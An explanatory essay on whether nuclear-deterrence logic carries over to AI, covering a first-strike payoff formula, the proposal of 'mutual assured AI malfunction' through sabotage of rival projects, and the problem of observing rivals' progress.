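By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other's cities even if the other attacked first. This condition, mutual assured destruction, meant that neither could expect to win a nuclear war, so both could accept some limits on their weapons without risking their survival. It helps explain why the superpowers restrained themselves, but not why countries without the bomb accepted inspectors.

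*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a formula for the gain that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying all the other side's weapons before it can respond, D is the damage if it does respond, and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 90 percent, the attacker would need to gain about 122 to justify attacking. If D is 10,000, it would need about 1,122, so the threat of greater damage makes an attack much less attractive. But if π reaches 100 percent, D disappears from the formula and a gain of 10 is enough.

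Some strategists fear that AI could push π close to 100 percent. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to strike back, or it might run a missile defence that lets nothing through. The leading country would then have much less reason to accept limits, and its rivals might attack before it gained that advantage. The closest nuclear parallel is the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with. The two countries did not go to war, but they also failed to agree on nuclear controls.

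The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks AI is unlikely to end this vulnerability. A country that fell behind in AI could still smuggle a bomb into an enemy city or hide one there in advance, and an attacker would have to be sure of stopping every such attempt. The Modern War Institute article adds that AI could help countries hide their own weapons as well as find other countries', for example with underwater drones that imitate submarines.

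Fearon's argument is convincing for AI only somewhat better than today's, but harder to judge for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They also point out that a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, so that each would remain exposed to the other's missiles. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could similarly reassure its AI rivals, without a treaty, by showing that it would not build systems able to overpower them. Soviet officials could count missile-defence sites from satellites, but China would find it much harder to see what an American model could do.

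The "mutual assured AI malfunction" that Hendrycks and colleagues propose does not depend on such promises. Rivals would respond to any attempt at dominance through AI with spying and covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, the bombing of data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain by making the attempt.

The main criticism is that rivals cannot reliably tell how far a project has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 even though they had been watching Chinese AI for years. A government could miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake a harmless project for a threat and start a conflict.

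A government that sabotages a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, so it cannot wait for proof that the project is an attempt at dominance. Suppose that one in fifty large AI projects is such an attempt, and that spies flag 90 percent of the real attempts but also 10 percent of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 real attempts and 98 harmless projects. If governments sabotaged every flagged project, about five out of six attacks would hit a harmless one. Nuclear deterrence also produced false alarms, but a country whose weapons could survive an attack could wait to see whether an attack had really happened.

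*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI projects would also need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that rival governments could no longer spy on and sabotage them. If developers made covert sabotage impossible, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider that situation dangerously unstable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress.

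Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. That may be true, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. A government might take the risk if it were certain that its rival was about to succeed, but that would be the hardest thing for it to know.

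Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, distinguishes a pre-emptive attack from a threat to act against countries that break agreed safety standards. Under such a threat, countries at least know what to avoid. Rivals who wanted sabotage to work as a deterrent would have to agree on which projects were dangerous and let each other check, as they would under a treaty.
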